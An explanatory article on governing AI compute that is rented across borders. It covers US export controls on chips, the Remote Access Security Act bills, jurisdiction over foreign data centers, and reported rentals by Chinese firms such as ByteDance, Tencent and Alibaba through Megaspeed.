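# Compute governance when computing power is rented abroad or shared between states

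## Who owns, runs and uses the computing power behind an AI model?

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power, or compute, that developers need to train and run their models. Specialized chips in large data centers supply most of it. To influence who builds the most capable models, a government can restrict the sale of those chips, make data centers check their customers, or require developers to report large training runs. The United States has gone furthest in using such measures. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes how US controls on advanced chips have widened steadily if unevenly since October 2022, with Chinese companies as the main target.

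*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives what is still the standard argument for governing AI through chips. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, so a government has little hope of controlling who has them. Chips are easier to control because a seller can refuse to hand them over, and officials can count both the chips and the operations they perform. A large training run takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which makes it hard to hide. A handful of firms also dominate the hardest steps of chip production, from design to fabrication. The market remains concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei make up the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI compute.

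Sastry and colleagues list several limits to this argument. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires, and some small specialized models could be dangerous without needing a big cluster. Renting also complicates the claim that a seller can exclude people from chips, because a company that rents computing power over a network doesn't need to own the chip or have it in its country.

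### The roles in the rental chain

Getting from a chip's design to a finished model involves several roles. The chip maker designs and sells the processor, but a separate foundry usually manufactures it. The chip owner buys it. The operator runs the data center that houses the chip, and may own the chips there or house them for someone else. The cloud provider rents out computing power over a network. Its basic product, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), is raw processing on which customers run their own software. A reseller rents or buys cloud capacity and sells it to its own customers. The customer is whoever signs the last contract in the chain. The model developer designs the training run and ends up with the model. The developer is often the customer, but not always.

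Google designs and owns its own AI chips, runs data centers, rents capacity to outsiders and trains the Gemini models. Epoch AI therefore cautions that the size of Google's chip fleet does not show how much compute its AI laboratory has. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic about 1.2 million, with wide margins of error on both figures. SpaceX, which trains its own models, now also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Renting is therefore normal among leading AI companies and does not suggest that a company has something to hide.

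Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63% in early 2024. A regulator who wants to know where the chips are can start with these five American companies, but has to ask them about their customers to find out who is using the chips.

The hardware trade also has middlemen. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), Nvidia's chips reach buyers directly, through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through a few big distributors, which sell mostly to many smaller hardware resellers around the world. These middlemen sell the chips themselves, while a cloud reseller sells hours on chips that stay in place, possibly at a site its staff have never visited.

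US regulators have recognized that several parties can share the roles in a single data center. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, had to decide who should apply for a special data center authorization under its AI Diffusion Rule, which it has since rescinded. In its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, BIS assigned the job to the owner of the chips. It also acknowledged that different parties might own the building, guard it, manage its digital security and use the compute, and it told applicants who could not vouch for everything themselves to name the other parties.

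In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) argued that renting out chips can make oversight easier than selling them. Once an exporter has sold a chip, it has little control over where the chip goes next and none over how it is used. A cloud provider keeps the chip. It can check a customer's identity repeatedly, already meters usage for billing, and can cut the customer off mid-job. These points are correct, but the advantage goes to whichever government can give the provider orders. Heim and Egan were writing mainly about American providers and the American government, and they warned that heavy restrictions could push customers toward providers in places with looser rules.

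### Three ways for a state to claim authority

A state needs a legal connection to a machine or a company before it can issue orders about it. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) call this connection a "jurisdictional hook" in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*. For compute, the hooks that matter are where the machine is located, where a company involved is headquartered, and where the technology in the chip comes from.

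The most familiar basis for a state's authority is the territorial principle in international law, which covers conduct on the state's own soil. The state that hosts a data center can therefore send inspectors into it. The principle also covers conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects inside the state's territory. This gives a government an argument for regulating a model that its residents use, even if all the chips are on another continent.

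Headquarters matter because a state also has authority over its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. Both the United States and China have passed laws that oblige their companies to answer government requests for data wherever the data is stored. A company's nationality can be unclear because a subsidiary is a legal person of the country that registered it, but its owner may be in another country. US chip rules treat a company as belonging to a country if it or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the corporate group, has its headquarters there. This test appears throughout the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule on rented computing power that took effect on November 19, 2026.

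The technology hook is mainly used by the United States. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, still apply to a controlled chip after it has left the country and changed hands. Avellar and Grunewald quote US government guidance on this point: "The law follows the goods." The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to certain chips made abroad with American technology or tools. Morrison Foerster note that BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips in November 2026. A sale between two Asian companies can therefore need US government permission, even if the chip never passed through the United States.

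The same division appears in research on national self-sufficiency. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper from the University of Oxford and Aalto University, breaks compute sovereignty into how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the firms whose chips the data centers use. A country can have a lot of AI compute on its territory while foreign companies own the data centers and supply the chips.

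Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, with data up to the third quarter of 2024. US companies were operators in only 18% of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48% of the total investment. An earlier version, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), suggests that influence through such operators may be the US government's second most powerful way to affect AI abroad, after chip export controls. The 48% is only a rough measure of these projects' share of computing capacity, because few projects disclose their capacity and the study uses investment instead. The dataset also counts a company as an operator if it either ran the facility or provided the cloud service, though different firms may do each. The researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects.

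None of this gives a state control by itself. Several governments can have a valid claim to the same data center. Richardson and colleagues stress that which one prevails depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation, and agreements between the states.

### The tools and the units

The export license is one of three main tools governments have. It is permission to send a controlled item to a particular destination or buyer, or for a particular use. The requirement applies to whoever sells or moves a chip, and until November 2026 US licensing did not directly cover renting one out.

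Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which come from banking, require a company to identify each customer and whoever controls that customer, both before and while serving them. A compute provider would collect details such as registration numbers, the names of beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control a company) and the intended use, then screen them against government blacklists.

A reporting threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer must notify a government or meet other duties. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set an early threshold of 10^26 operations.

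The license applies to the chip, the know-your-customer (KYC) rules to the customer, and the threshold to the training run. A company that owns, runs and uses the computing power has all three duties, but when these roles are split, the duties fall to separate firms that may know very little about each other.

The tools also use different units, which can be confused with each other. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second.

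US export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation, meaning the number of binary digits used to store each number. Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure relies on "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero. Without it the chip does half as many, 1,979 trillion "dense" operations, and the dense figure is the one that counts:

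1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or a TPP of about 15,800.

The H100 works half as fast at 16 bits, and 989.5 × 16 gives the same TPP. The rules multiply by the bit length so that a chip has one TPP, whichever of these formats its user picks. The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual values, according to the copy of the EAR on the website CustomsMobile. A thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of 15.8 million, above the 12 million at which the November 2026 rule starts to require licenses.

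Aggregate TPP describes installed capacity: how much a customer could do at a given moment. It leaves out how long the customer keeps going. To get from capacity to use, Avellar and Grunewald give this formula:

FLOP used = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips.

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves in practice. If those thousand H100s run 8-bit operations at 40% of their peak for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they perform about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP. To reach 10^26 FLOP, a developer would need about 16,000 chips for the same 90 days, or the original thousand for about four years. A limit on capacity and a threshold for total use can therefore give opposite results for the same customer. The total also depends on arithmetic precision, since a developer who trains at 16 bits gets only half as many FLOP from the same chips in the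 same time, even though their TPP is the same.

### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a technology group headquartered in China has a subsidiary in Singapore that wants to train a language model. The subsidiary signs a contract with a cloud reseller, also in Singapore, to use 4,000 H100s for 90 days. The reseller rents the chips from a Malaysian company that owns them and runs the data center in Malaysia where they are installed. An American company designed the chips. When training ends, the subsidiary offers the model to customers in the European Union.

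The chips have an aggregate TPP of about 63 million. If they run as in the example above, the training run uses about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Role | Who holds it | States that could claim authority, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | American design company | United States (headquarters) |
| Chip owner, operator and first cloud provider | Malaysian company | Malaysia (place, headquarters); United States (technology in the chips) |
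| Reseller | Singapore company | Singapore (place, headquarters) |
| Customer and model developer | Singapore subsidiary | Singapore (place, registration); China (headquarters of the parent) |
| Supplier of the model in the EU | Singapore subsidiary | European Union (effects on its territory); Singapore and China, as above |

Five authorities, counting the EU as one, would claim rather different powers. Malaysia can enter the building. The United States needs Malaysian consent to do that, but it can threaten to stop the operator's next shipment of chips, and an operator with no other source of comparable hardware will take that seriously. China can put pressure on the parent company, and through it on the subsidiary. The EU has no control over the hardware, but it can set conditions for selling the model to Europeans after the training run is over. Singapore has authority over both companies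 that signed the rental contract, but not over any of the machines.

Small changes to the facts can change these claims. If an American company ran the Malaysian data center, the United States could give the operator orders directly, as one of its own nationals. If the Chinese group sold the subsidiary to a Singaporean investor halfway through training, China would lose its claim through the parent, even though the engineers, the contract and the chips would stay where they were.

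Who counts as the "model developer" is also less clear than the table suggests. The subsidiary signed the contract, but the people who wrote the training code might work for the parent in China and log in from there, and the finished model might go straight back to them. The Malaysian operator might not notice, because its contract is with the reseller. The reseller knows the subsidiary but may not have asked who owns it. The American chip maker knows at most who bought the chips. The Chinese parent's name may well appear in none of the paperwork.

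## When does renting a chip abroad count as an export?

Until November 2026, BIS did not treat the sale of computing power as an export. US export law would therefore usually have allowed the rental in the invented case even if the paperwork had named the Chinese parent.

### What has to happen to an item

The US controls are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets the President control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items, and the President has delegated that power to BIS, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). An export sends an item out of the United States, a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes the item's user or use within a single foreign country. An item can be software, a commodity such as a chip, or "technology", meaning know-how such as designs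 and technical data.

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, it makes a "deemed export" to that person's home country, even though nothing crosses a border (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). No equivalent rule covers chips, because a foreigner who runs a program on a chip does not receive the chip.

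According to Latham & Watkins, US export law covers everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, foreign-made goods with enough American content, and certain foreign-made "direct products" of American technology or software. The direct products matter most for AI, because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of Nvidia's advanced chips. Under the foreign direct product rule, such a chip is subject to the EAR if it is powerful enough to be on the control list and either derives from specified American technology or was made in a plant that depends on American equipment. Shipping it from Taiwan to Malaysia is then a reexport.

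So the 4,000 H100s in the Malaysian data center were subject to US law the whole time the Chinese subsidiary used them, but there was no event for the law to regulate. The chips stayed in their racks and kept the same owner while the customer sent instructions and received results.

### The opinions of 2009 and 2014

BIS took this position long before anyone trained a large language model. In October 2008, someone asked it how the EAR applied to "grid" and "cloud" computing. BIS (2009) replied with an advisory opinion, a letter that applies the regulations to the facts an inquirer describes. It concluded that selling computing capacity was outside the regulations because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user."

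The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. It was also not the exporter if the customer exported data that the computation had produced, because the main benefit went to the customer. On that reasoning, a provider would not be the exporter of a trained model that its customer downloaded, though the question of trained models had not come up in 2009.

Five years later, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the argument to software. The inquirer described an online store whose customers used programs on the seller's servers without downloading them. A foreign user sent in data and got processed data back. BIS concluded that the seller had not exported software, although it might have exported technology. Latham & Watkins credits this opinion with letting the online software industry grow quickly, since companies did not have to treat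 every customer interaction as a possible export.

Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* criticized the distinction, calling the question metaphysical and pointing out that a remote user works with the program exactly as if it were on a local hard drive. The objection is stronger for chips. A remote user of a program doesn't get a copy to keep and pass on, as someone who downloads it does, but most people who want an AI chip want only the computation, and renting gives them all of it. There is still a basis for the line BIS drew, because an owner, unlike a tenant, can resell a chip, take it apart or move it somewhere no inspector will go.

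The US Export Administration Regulations sometimes treat access as an export. Latham & Watkins notes that since 2016, a company has been able to keep properly encrypted technology or source code on many foreign servers without exporting it. The export happens when the company gives someone abroad the password or decryption key. Giving someone abroad the password to a rented chip is not an export in this sense, because it provides processing time but no controlled technology or source code.

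The industry relied on these opinions, but they were narrow. Latham & Watkins stress that they were specific to their facts, covered providers' duties but not users', and were never meant to be a complete set of rules. BIS itself warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations.

### Buying needs a license where renting did not

The exemption mattered more once BIS closed the obvious route around its chip controls. The controls of October 2022 dealt mainly with shipments to China, which left Chinese groups free to buy chips through subsidiaries elsewhere. In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force since November 17, 2023, the bureau added the headquarters test. From then on an exporter needed a license to send advanced chips to any company that the test assigned to Macau or to Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of arms-embargoed countries,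 which includes China. The location of the subsidiary made no difference. (Joint ventures are harder to place.)

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved the headquarters requirement, for the most powerful class of chips, out of its original section of the EAR and into a new worldwide license requirement. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, which left it unclear for about a year whether the older headquarters requirement still applied. On May 31, 2026, BIS stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the headquarters requirement still applied to every destination outside the United States because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS added that bona fide data center operators did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had. Crowell & Moring (2026), another law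 firm, advised exporters to trace the ultimate ownership of their customers wherever those customers operate.

The guidance did not mention renting, so although a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary needed a license to buy 4,000 H100s and put them in a Malaysian building, it could rent the same chips in the same building from someone else without one. Freshfields describes operators in parts of Southeast Asia and the Middle East that built a business on this difference by buying chips and selling access to customers in countries that could not import them. The *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and three co-signatories, gives the example of the Chinese company Tencent, which could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips but reportedly secured access to 15,000 of them through a Japanese provider, Datasection.

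### Exceptions before November 2026

Sending a rental customer controlled software, or unpublished manuals and technical help, has always counted as an export. In practice this is a small obstacle to renting, since much of the software people use to reach a cloud service is publicly available.

A more serious exception, in section 744.6 of the EAR, requires a "U.S. person" (broadly, an American citizen, resident or company) to get a license for any service that the person knows will directly assist certain missile programs, or chemical or biological weapons programs anywhere. BIS confirmed in 2009 that cloud services counted. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability that the service would give such help, but providers had no duty to ask who their customers were and so would seldom have had such knowledge. The rule applied only to U.S. persons, so it would not have covered the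 Malaysian operator in the invented case unless Americans took part in the service.

The 2009 opinion contains a third exception, which concerns computers that had left the United States under a license exception called APP. Their export was conditional on nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, not gaining access to them "either physically or computationally". BIS could evidently restrict remote use by attaching a condition to the hardware. It held that the condition still applied after a cloud company acquired the machine, but waived it wherever a service spread its work over many machines and nobody could tell which one a given user had reached, as is normal for a cloud.

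On May 13, 2025, the day it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS issued three guidance documents that, according to the research company Kharon, focused more narrowly on China's access. In one of them, a policy statement on foreign cloud providers, BIS warned that an exporter could need a license to ship advanced chips to such a provider if it knew that the provider would use them to train AI models for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning also covered chips already delivered, where a new use could count as an in-country transfer, and Americans who supported the training.

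This was a change of direction, because it tied the license for a chip to who would rent it. But the license requirement applied only if the exporter knew about both the customer and the military purpose, and a general-purpose language model has no single purpose. A company that trained one for a commercial chatbot could later supply it to an army, and the exporter would have had little reason to know that when it shipped the chips.

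In January 2026, BIS issued a rule on license applications for certain advanced chips. Applicants had to show that the buyer would screen remote users. They also had to list any remote users who were located in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered in one of them. The rule gave officials some information about remote users, but only when shipping the chips required a license.

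### The Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress concluded that BIS needed a new power. The House passed a first bill in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler introduced a new version, H.R. 2683, in April 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0. The full House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

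The bill printed in the Congressional Record as *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) adds a fourth regulated event to the existing three. "Remote access" occurs when a foreign person uses a network connection to reach an item under US export jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's location. The access must be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent, and the Secretary of Commerce must determine that the use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Most of the remaining text inserts "remote access" into the 2018 Act's passages on licenses, violations and penalties. The bill does not specify whether the customer's or the provider's negligence counts, which could cause trouble, but it keeps the existing standard of intent for criminal cases.

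Representative Bill Huizenga summarized the case for the bill to the House: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." But the bill imposes no controls by itself. BIS would still have to write regulations specifying which items, customers and uses need a license.

The Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), S. 3519, is narrower in almost every respect. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced it in December 2025 with Tom Cotton and Chris Coons.

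| | House bill (H.R. 2683) | Senate bill (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of sensitive goods |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and persons tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Service | Any network connection, including cloud services | Infrastructure as a service only |
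| User's location | Anywhere away from the item | Away from the item and outside the United States |
| Risk | Use "could pose a serious risk" | Use "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
| End date | None | Ten years after enactment |

At least one of the bill's supporters seems to have confused the two texts. On the House floor, Representative Michael Baumgartner described remote access as access by "foreign persons of concern" from a short list of countries. That limit is in the Senate bill. The text the House was voting on covers customers in Canada as well as China if the Secretary finds a serious risk.

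The kind of service matters most for AI training. Besides infrastructure as a service, many providers sell platform as a service, in which they also manage the software environment and the customer brings code and data. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished program, such as a chatbot. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), objects that the Senate bill covers only infrastructure as a service. A Chinese company barred from renting bare chips could train the same model on a managed platform running on identical chips. The paper proposes adding platform services to the bill's definition, including any managed service on which a customer can develop, train, fine-tune or operate an AI model.

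The objection is sound, because in the invented case the Singapore reseller would only need to put a training platform on top of the Malaysian capacity before selling it on. BIS could perhaps still regulate the raw rental between the Malaysian owner and the reseller, but the customer in that rental is a Singapore company with no Chinese parent, which the Senate bill does not cover.

IAPS observes that the House text appears to extend the definition to software services, which could give BIS authority over foreigners' access to American AI models as well as to chips. The Secretary of Commerce has already sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a license before it exported or transferred its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals. The letter relied on existing controls on military-intelligence uses. IAPS found it unclear whether those controls cover someone who uses a model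 over the internet without receiving its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), but Anthropic shut off access anyway. IAPS argues that a statute spelling out what BIS may do in such cases would be better than officials stretching powers designed for something else. It does not conclude that Congress should leave software services out.

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association with 80 member companies, objected to the bill's breadth in a September 2025 letter to congressional leaders. ITI (2025) argued that controls on remote access could make American companies less competitive and push other countries toward Chinese technology. It asked Congress to confine any bill to specific concerns such as computing power, quantum information science and malicious cyber activity. It also said that new licensing under a separate chip bill would strain BIS's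 limited staff. ITI acknowledged improvements in an earlier McCormick–Wyden text, offered as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

Supporters, including ARI in its letter, reply that the Act creates no new restrictions. That is correct as a description of the text, but it does not really meet the objection, because the companies are worried about what BIS might do with the authority. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* suggests that perhaps not every cloud service would be affected, because the Secretary must first find a serious risk. The effect on competitiveness depends largely on the customer. ARI quotes a Tencent executive who called the shortage of graphics cards and computing resources the company's most severe problem in AI, so Chinese developers have no equally good supplier. A Brazilian bank that has to fill in forms to rent ordinary cloud capacity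 does have alternatives, but the Senate bill's short list of countries would spare it most of the paperwork.

According to Freshfields, the Senate bill was still waiting for a vote at the end of July 2026 and might pass as part of the defense authorization bill for 2027. There was no sign by early December that the Senate had passed it.

The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced on June 26, 2026, takes a different approach. According to the press release *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), it would let cloud providers tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. Current law generally forbids providers to give customers' content or records to the government, so a company that reports its suspicions takes a legal risk. Moolenaar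 said in the release that the bill would require platforms to verify their users' identity, but the release otherwise describes only voluntary reporting. The bill does not appear to have moved beyond introduction. It would do little about the Malaysian operator, which is not an American company and may not want to report its best customer.

A draft bill in the U.S. Congress (2026), dated April 14, is more demanding. It would require the Secretary to adopt, within a year of enactment, an export control policy for AI hardware that includes remote access to it by "any entity of concern".

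### What a statute would add

How badly BIS needs new authority is in dispute. When McCormick introduced S. 3519, he said that the bureau "has no authority to require a license" for remote access (Office of Sen. Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). In its letter, ARI claims only that the 2018 Act does not *explicitly* authorize such controls. The advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 support this weaker claim. They interpret BIS's own regulations, which BIS can amend, and they predate the 2018 Act.

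In November 2026 BIS acted without Congress, leaving the opinions in place but requiring licenses for chips bound for data centers that will serve large Chinese customers. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows the old exemption considerably without overturning it. Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

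A control of this kind still applies only when something happens to the chip itself, such as an export. If one American company sells chips to another, which installs them in Virginia, no export takes place, so a license requirement for exports does not apply, even if every customer logs in from Shanghai. Both versions of the Remote Access Security Act would cover those chips, because the user's connection triggers the control in both.

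Timing is also a problem. An operator may buy its chips in good faith and sign its first Chinese customer two years later. BIS would then have to show that somebody knew of the plan when the chips were shipped, or argue that renting to the new customer counts as an in-country transfer. If BIS had authority over access itself, it could require a license for the rental contract and revoke that license later. The provider could then cut the customer off in the middle of a job, which Heim and Egan saw as an advantage of renting.

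The Act would also change who is responsible. Under a chip-based rule, whoever exports, reexports or transfers the hardware is responsible. The House bill would allow penalties against both a company that unlawfully provides remote access and the customer that uses it, and BIS could ban offenders from providing or using such access. Baker McKenzie notes that this would extend to non-US parties. The Act would not make it easier to collect a fine from a Malaysian operator, and neither bill would help BIS identify the customer behind a reseller.

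A company could also challenge a direct ban on renting in court, arguing that Congress gave BIS power over exports, reexports and transfers, and that renting is none of these. A statute would settle that argument, but it would not oblige BIS to act. Under either version of the Remote Access Security Act, a future administration could decline to write the regulations, or write them and then not enforce them, as happened with the AI Diffusion Rule.

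## How much computing power have Chinese companies rented abroad?

Nobody has a reliable figure, because cloud providers do not publish how much capacity they rent to Chinese customers. The newsletter ChinaTalk asked the four big American providers while researching *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, but none of them would say. The better guesses for the spring of 2026 are roughly 1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on a chip's peak 8-bit speed relative to that of an H100. That is a little less than Anthropic alone used at the end of 2025.

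These guesses rely heavily on press reports about individual deals, and the reports mix up activities that the law treats differently. In the kind of rental that was generally lawful until November 2026, a company that is not Chinese-owned buys the chips, keeps them outside China and sells computing time to a Chinese customer. In a front purchase, the buyer gets around the headquarters test by hiding that a Chinese company controls it or is the real purchaser. Smuggling means moving restricted chips into China without a license.

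### Rentals from known providers

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has leased servers with H100 chips from Aolani Cloud in Malaysia since February 2025. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported a much larger plan, in which, according to Reuters's summary, Aolani would install about 500 systems with roughly 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H100, and has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so the cluster would be equivalent to about 90,000 H100s. ByteDance wanted it for research outside China and for customers around the world.

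Aolani would own and operate the machines, according to Tom's Hardware, which also noted that Aolani had only about $100 million worth of hardware at the time and that it was unclear who would pay for 25 times as much. If ByteDance put up the money and held a claim on the chips, the deal would start to look like a purchase through a front company. Aolani told The Decoder that its customers neither own the chips nor have claims over them, and that it follows all the export rules. Nvidia's spokesman said that the rules "allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries." By the companies' account, the deal is a lawful rental, and nobody has produced evidence to the contrary.

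Tencent's reported deal in Japan is easier to classify. The chips are in a data center near Osaka run by Datasection, a Japanese company that moved from marketing services into AI infrastructure in 2024 and has a second site in Sydney. Datasection owns the chips and rents out the computing power, according to Benzinga (2025), citing the Financial Times. One large customer signed contracts worth more than $1.2 billion for "a significant portion" of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips, according to a Financial Times passage quoted by Wccftech. That customer deals with Datasection through a third party, and people familiar with the matter identified it as Tencent. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, would neither confirm nor deny this, according to Asianet Newsable. The 15,000 chips often attributed to Tencent are therefore Datasection's whole fleet at the time.

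Datasection agreed in July 2025 to buy 5,000 B200s for $272 million, backed by a three-year customer contract worth $406 million, MEXC reports. If that contract covers only those chips, the customer pays about $3 per chip per hour, and Datasection earns back the price of the chips in about two years, before electricity and other costs. That return is enough to explain the business without a hidden Chinese owner.

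INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, is a much smaller customer. It used around 2,300 Blackwell chips through a data center in Indonesia to train AI for finance and science, according to a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report cited by Tan (2026) in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. Tan treats this as a legal rental but does not say who owns the chips.

Tan argues that INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to fine-tune a frontier model but "orders of magnitude fewer" than a company would need to train a new one. That is fair for the largest models of 2026, but it understates what the cluster can do. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, was among the best open models in the world when it came out in December 2024. DeepSeek disclosed that the training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. INF Tech's chips have the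 computing power of about 5,750 H100s, so they could do the same number of operations in roughly three weeks if they ran as efficiently.

Other reports are vaguer. Alibaba and ByteDance both train language models in Southeast Asian data centers, but press accounts differ on which chips they use. TechSpot mentions chips related to the H100 and A100, while Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) names the H20, which Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market. An H20 has about 15% of the arithmetic power of the full-strength chip of its generation, so an estimate of total computing power based on the wrong chip could be off by a factor of six or more.

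Tan thinks Chinese companies probably also rent chips inside the United States, but that they prefer third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home.

### Megaspeed

The most disputed company is Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from zero to $294 million, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Its sole owner is Swiftdata, another Singapore company, and both companies list the same two people as their only officers. Megaspeed has no Chinese parent on paper, and the headquarters test did not stop it from buying advanced chips.

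Part of Megaspeed's business appears to be very large-scale rental. Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, covering $13.3 billion in deals for Nvidia hardware. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline uses Singapore dollars, describes two entries for Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. One is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and the other is a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems. Both amended an existing agreement for computing power from overseas data centers. If every system is a 72-chip rack like those in the Aolani plan, Apex was reserving about 76,000 chips.

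Apex was paying a lot of money in advance. The two entries come to about $3.45 million per system, compared with about $5 million per system in the Aolani plan. A customer who advances most of the price of the hardware still doesn't own it, but renting chips this way is not very different from having somebody buy them for you. Reuters could not tell from the documents who finally used the computing power, or whether anyone in China had remote access to it. It also found no evidence in them that hardware had reached China.

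Megaspeed is suspected of smuggling mainly because it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists the missing 50,000 in its database of alleged diversions, as about 111,000 H100-equivalents. The missing chips could instead have been in a warehouse or in transit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

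On December 8, 2026, US prosecutors made the most direct accusation so far, charging a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, with financing purchases of Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinating the servers' shipment to China (The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026)). He allegedly used his own companies to hide who the orders were for (CNA's *Chinese national faces charges in US over illegal Nvidia chip shipments* (2026)), so the case combines a front purchase with smuggling. The indictment ties him to an earlier case involving $2.5 billion worth of servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro. One of his two co-defendants, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty. Shao and the other co-defendant are fugitives.

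Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. Super Micro, which has also not been charged, blames "three rogue individuals" and says it stopped doing business with Megaspeed in February 2025. The US government blacklisted both Megaspeed and Apex on November 23, 2026, over possible diversion. Alibaba disputes the listing and says it has never diverted chips in violation of US rules. Singapore's home affairs ministry found "insufficient evidence" that Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang, had committed offenses related to false declarations about the company's servers, but the ministry's other investigations continue, according to a CNN report excerpted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026).

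For now, the Alibaba contracts appear to be lawful rentals, though it is unclear who really bought the hardware. The smuggling allegation concerns other transactions, and no court has ruled on it.

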